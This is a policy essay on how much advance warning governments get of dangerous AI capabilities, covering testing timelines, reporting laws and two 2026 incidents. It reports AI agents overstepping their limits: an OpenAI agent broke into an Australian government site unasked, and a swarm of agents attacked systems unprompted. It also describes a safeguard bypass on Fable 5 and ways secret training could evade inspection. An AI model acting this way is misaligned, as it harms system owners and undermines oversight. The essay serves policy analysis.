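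*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a critique from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, tested the theory on data from past training runs. The longest run had lasted six months, which ruled out only the shortest of the theory's limits, which was 5.4 months at the time. But developers did not seem to be making the trade-off that the theory describes. On average, their chips were two and a half years out of date. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that researchers cannot plan around improvements in hardware and software because these are too hard to predict.

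The critique also questions two of the theory's assumptions. New chips come out every one or two years, so a developer that waits a few months often gets the same ones. A company can also keep using its chips after a training run, so buying them late is less wasteful than the theory implies. The critique concludes that the theory is flawed but its limits are still plausible, and suggests a rough limit of six months for training runs before 2030. In a reply, a member of Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the disadvantages of a late release, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold.

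Competition alone makes multi-year runs unattractive, even if nobody does the calculation. But a secret project could last longer than any single run. A laboratory could do several shorter runs in a row, keep every model for itself and start each run with what it learned from the last. Short runs are also harder to catch. An inspector who visits a data centre once a year, on a random day, has a one in four chance of arriving during a three-month run.

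### New methods on existing chips

A developer could also surprise governments by finding a method that gets more capability from existing chips. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* attributes the saving to improvements such as a mixture-of-experts design and less precise arithmetic. A site the size of Amazon's at New Carlisle provides about 2.8 million chip-hours every four hours, so a training run that small would barely show up in its records and wouldn't require a new building.

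However, DeepSeek's most useful methods work best at large scale. If most innovations are like this, construction would still give governments useful warning. It would give them less warning about the leading companies, because those companies already have enough chips to try a new method at a scale nobody has used before.

### Trends in test scores

Test scores are a better guide than construction to what models can do. For example, if the time horizon of closed models keeps doubling every 5.5 months, they should go from handling 12-hour tasks to handling 40-hour tasks in about nine and a half months.

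Dangerous abilities don't always follow the trend. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cybersecurity, so a government that expected to have a year to prepare would have had five months. Public scores also leave out most models that companies haven't released. A general index cannot show whether a model can do a specific dangerous thing, such as shut down a power grid.

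Statements by company executives may also give governments warning, since executives know more about unreleased models than outsiders do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The essay describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. Unlike an index, this warning includes a specific event and a timeframe. But it is one executive's guess, and a government would need access to the company's evidence to judge it.

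### How long outside testers get

Tests before release can show that a model has a particular ability. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the access times that developers and outside testers have disclosed. An AI model did most of the compiling and a person spot-checked the results, so entries may contain errors.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Disclosed testing time or access |
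|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | first access four weeks before release, with three weeks of testing |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

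Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of systemic risk. Only GPT-5's four weeks would meet that standard, and METR's actual testing was shorter. Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the right experiments would have taken a lot of time.

Outside testers may now get less time with models before release. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its release, while outside testers seem to have worked on GPT-4o for about two and a half months before launch. But many developers don't disclose any testing times, so the published cases may not be typical. The tested version can also differ from the public one.

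These tests can give warning before a model's public release, but they come too late for its first internal use, because company staff may already have been working with it for months. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to each frontier company, including to the way it trains models, and Anthropic has committed to this. They could notice a dangerous ability much earlier, but a government would benefit only if the evaluators were free to report it. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment show how much of the evidence a company might want to keep private.

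### Duties to notify the authorities

Laws in the EU, California and New York require developers of large models to disclose some information. *Beware delaying public deployment* summarises the main requirements that apply before release. The deadlines below come from the laws as enacted.

| Law | Before release | After a serious incident | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP | report without undue delay | since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
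| California's SB 53 | publish a report on the model and its risks | report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | publish a similar report | report within 72 hours | from January 2027 |

The EU could get notice early in a training run. Grok 4's training used 50 times as much computation as the EU threshold, so a developer doing the same run in 90 days would pass the threshold on the second day. It would have to notify the Commission by about day 16, more than ten weeks before training ended. The deadline comes earlier if the developer knows in advance that it will pass the threshold. But the Commission would learn only the size of the training run from the notice, not what the model can do. The Act also regulates models for the EU market, so a company that used a model only in its American offices could probably avoid notifying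 the Commission.

The American reports come later but contain more information. Most of SB 53's requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

The deadlines for reporting incidents start only once the developer knows about them, and SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the categories in the definition involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. One covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An AI agent that broke into a foreign government's website and hurt nobody might not qualify. If it did, the developer would have to tell California's emergency office, not the government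 that most needed to know.

### The Medicare breach

In mid-2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes aggregate data on health spending, after the site denied it information. Nobody had asked the agent to break in. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and most other reports date the breach to June, but ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives 18 July.

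OpenAI told the government about the breach on 10 September, in an email to a department's generic address. That was 54 days after the breach if it happened on 18 July, or 72 to 101 days after if it happened in June. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing 12 days after the email. Australia's own security agencies had not noticed the breach.

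The breach did little direct harm. The agent accessed no personal information, and officials closed the site and moved its data to more secure systems. But it was a valuable warning, because it showed what AI agents might do to a more important system. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government for being slow to consider the wider implications, because its procedures were designed for deliberate attacks by people and officials weren't sure whether this was a new kind of incident.

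OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing its models' activity involving several Australian departments, so a 72-hour deadline starting at the discovery might have eliminated much less than the whole delay. To get earlier warning, a government would also need the developer to monitor its agents closely, or need to detect the agents itself.

The review recommended that Australia consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines. On 10 November, the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for not reporting cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the new laws would start in 2027. Australia would therefore have a reporting duty about half a year after the breach at the earliest.

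### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government acted much faster in June 2026, when it got Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an order barring foreign nationals from both models |
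| 12 June, late evening | Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is available to the public again |

Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* also dates the controls from 12 to 30 June. The public lost access to Fable 5 for about 19 days. The order covered only foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees, but the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately.

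A report by Amazon researchers prompted the government to act. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one of them. According to 9to5Mac, an administration official told Axios that the government acted because another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. Axios also reported that officials had earlier tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing the model.

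Anthropic disputes that the report revealed a serious danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the order gave no details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It later found that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but anyone with access to those models could repeat the test. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

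Politics may also have played a part. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment of Anthropic. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. The government therefore might not react as quickly to a similar report about another company, although it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

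The case is still good evidence about speed. American officials and AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release, but the finding that prompted the order reached the government only after the model was public. Once the government decided to act, the withdrawal took a few hours, because the government already had the power to impose export controls and Anthropic had not published the models' weights.

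New laws take much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could enforce its rules for general-purpose models only from August 2026, more than five years later. SB 53 took about a year from its introduction in January 2025 to its first day in force. The RAISE Act will take about 22 months. At the recent rate of doubling, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete grows about 4.5-fold in a year and 16-fold in 22 months. A government that wants to respond within weeks therefore needs to have the legal power to do so already when the warning arrives.

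### An invented capability on three timelines

A developer that built an AI agent able to take complete control of an organisation's computer network could misuse the agent as soon as it worked. Criminals could use it after release, and if many firms came to rely on it, one fault could disrupt them all at once. How much warning governments get of each event depends partly on what limits deployment.

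All three versions below assume that training takes three months, that release follows four months later (as with o3), and that outside testers get access a month before release. An open-weight model catches up six months after release. The other assumptions differ:

- If compute is the limit, the developer must first wait two years for a new data centre. Wide use comes 18 months after release, when there are enough chips to run about 30 times as many agents.
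- If algorithms are the limit, training starts on existing chips as soon as researchers find a new method. Existing customers switch to the new model within two months.
- If adoption is the limit, the chips and methods already exist. Wide use comes when a quarter of employees use the agent daily. At six percentage points a year, this takes about 50 months.

| Invented timeline, in months | Compute-limited | Algorithm-limited | Adoption-limited |
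|---|---|---|---|
| Developer orders a data centre | 0 | – | – |
| Training starts | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| First internal use | 27 | 3 | 3 |
| Outside tests start | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Public release | 31 | 7 | 7 |
| Open-weight model catches up | 37 | 13 | 13 |
| Wide use | 49 | 9 | 57 |

Subtracting the date of each signal from the date of each event gives the warning time:

| Warning before | Compute-limited, from construction | Compute-limited, from tests | Algorithm-limited, from tests | Adoption-limited, from tests |
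|---|---|---|---|---|
| First internal use | 27 months | none | none | none |
| Public release | 31 months | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Wide use | 49 months | 19 months | 3 months | 51 months |

Construction gives governments more than two years' warning of every event, but nobody could tell from the building site that the model would be able to take over computer networks. Tests reveal that ability, but only one month before release in all three versions. If testers got three working days, as AISI did with Claude Opus 4.6, governments would have almost no warning of it.

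What limits deployment therefore matters most to governments preparing for wide use. If adoption is the limit, a government could pass a law after seeing the test results, even if the law took as long as the RAISE Act. If compute is the limit, it would have time for a law that passed as quickly as SB 53. If algorithms are the limit, it would have to rely on powers it already had. But slow adoption would not protect anyone from a criminal who started using the agent on the day of its release.

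The figure of 51 months also depends heavily on the assumption that firms adopt the agent as slowly as American employees took up AI in general. If the agent arrives as an update to software that firms already use, they could switch in about two months, and the adoption-limited version would match the algorithm-limited one.

Testing the model when staff first use it would add three months of warning in every version. A required wait before internal use could do more, because if outside tests began at the start of a 60- to 90-day wait, governments would get two to three months' warning even of the first internal use.

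### Whether holding back a release gives more warning

Developers usually hold back a model to give defenders time to prepare, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In that case, the delay also gave the public more warning, because Anthropic announced what the model could do.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the opposite is more likely in general. If a company keeps its best model to itself, the public sees only older models and underestimates how fast AI is advancing, while the company can use the new model to develop an even better one. The essay's main concern is AI systems that can take over AI research. If such a system has harmful goals, it could build them into its successors, and by the time the public could use one of those successors, it might be too late to intervene. The essay therefore recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development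 and internal use.

The essay acknowledges that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also acknowledges that earlier release would give rivals a better tool for their own AI research, which it considers plausibly the biggest disadvantage of its proposal. It suggests that filters could stop people from using the model for AI research.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the developer reveals what it is holding back. Suppose that a rival will publish an equally capable open-weight model five months after a company finishes training its own:

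| What the company does | Public warning before criminals can use the ability |
|---|---|
| Releases the model immediately | none |
| Announces the ability immediately and releases the model after four months | 4 months |
| Holds the model for four months without telling anyone | none |
| Announces the ability and never releases the model | 5 months |

For misuse, announcing the ability while delaying release gives the most warning. Delaying release in secret gives the public no more warning than immediate release, although the company could still use the time to improve its safeguards. The essay argues that access for selected partners loses most of the benefits of release, which could make an announcement a poor substitute. People may also not believe a company's description of a model they can't try. But governments can act on reliable test results before the whole public has used the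 model.

For risks from internal use, the timing of public release matters less than what the authorities know about models inside the company. SB 53's summaries of internal risks could help, but they go to the state rather than the public. If the summaries arrive every three months, a company could use a new model internally for most of a four-month release lag before the state learned of it.
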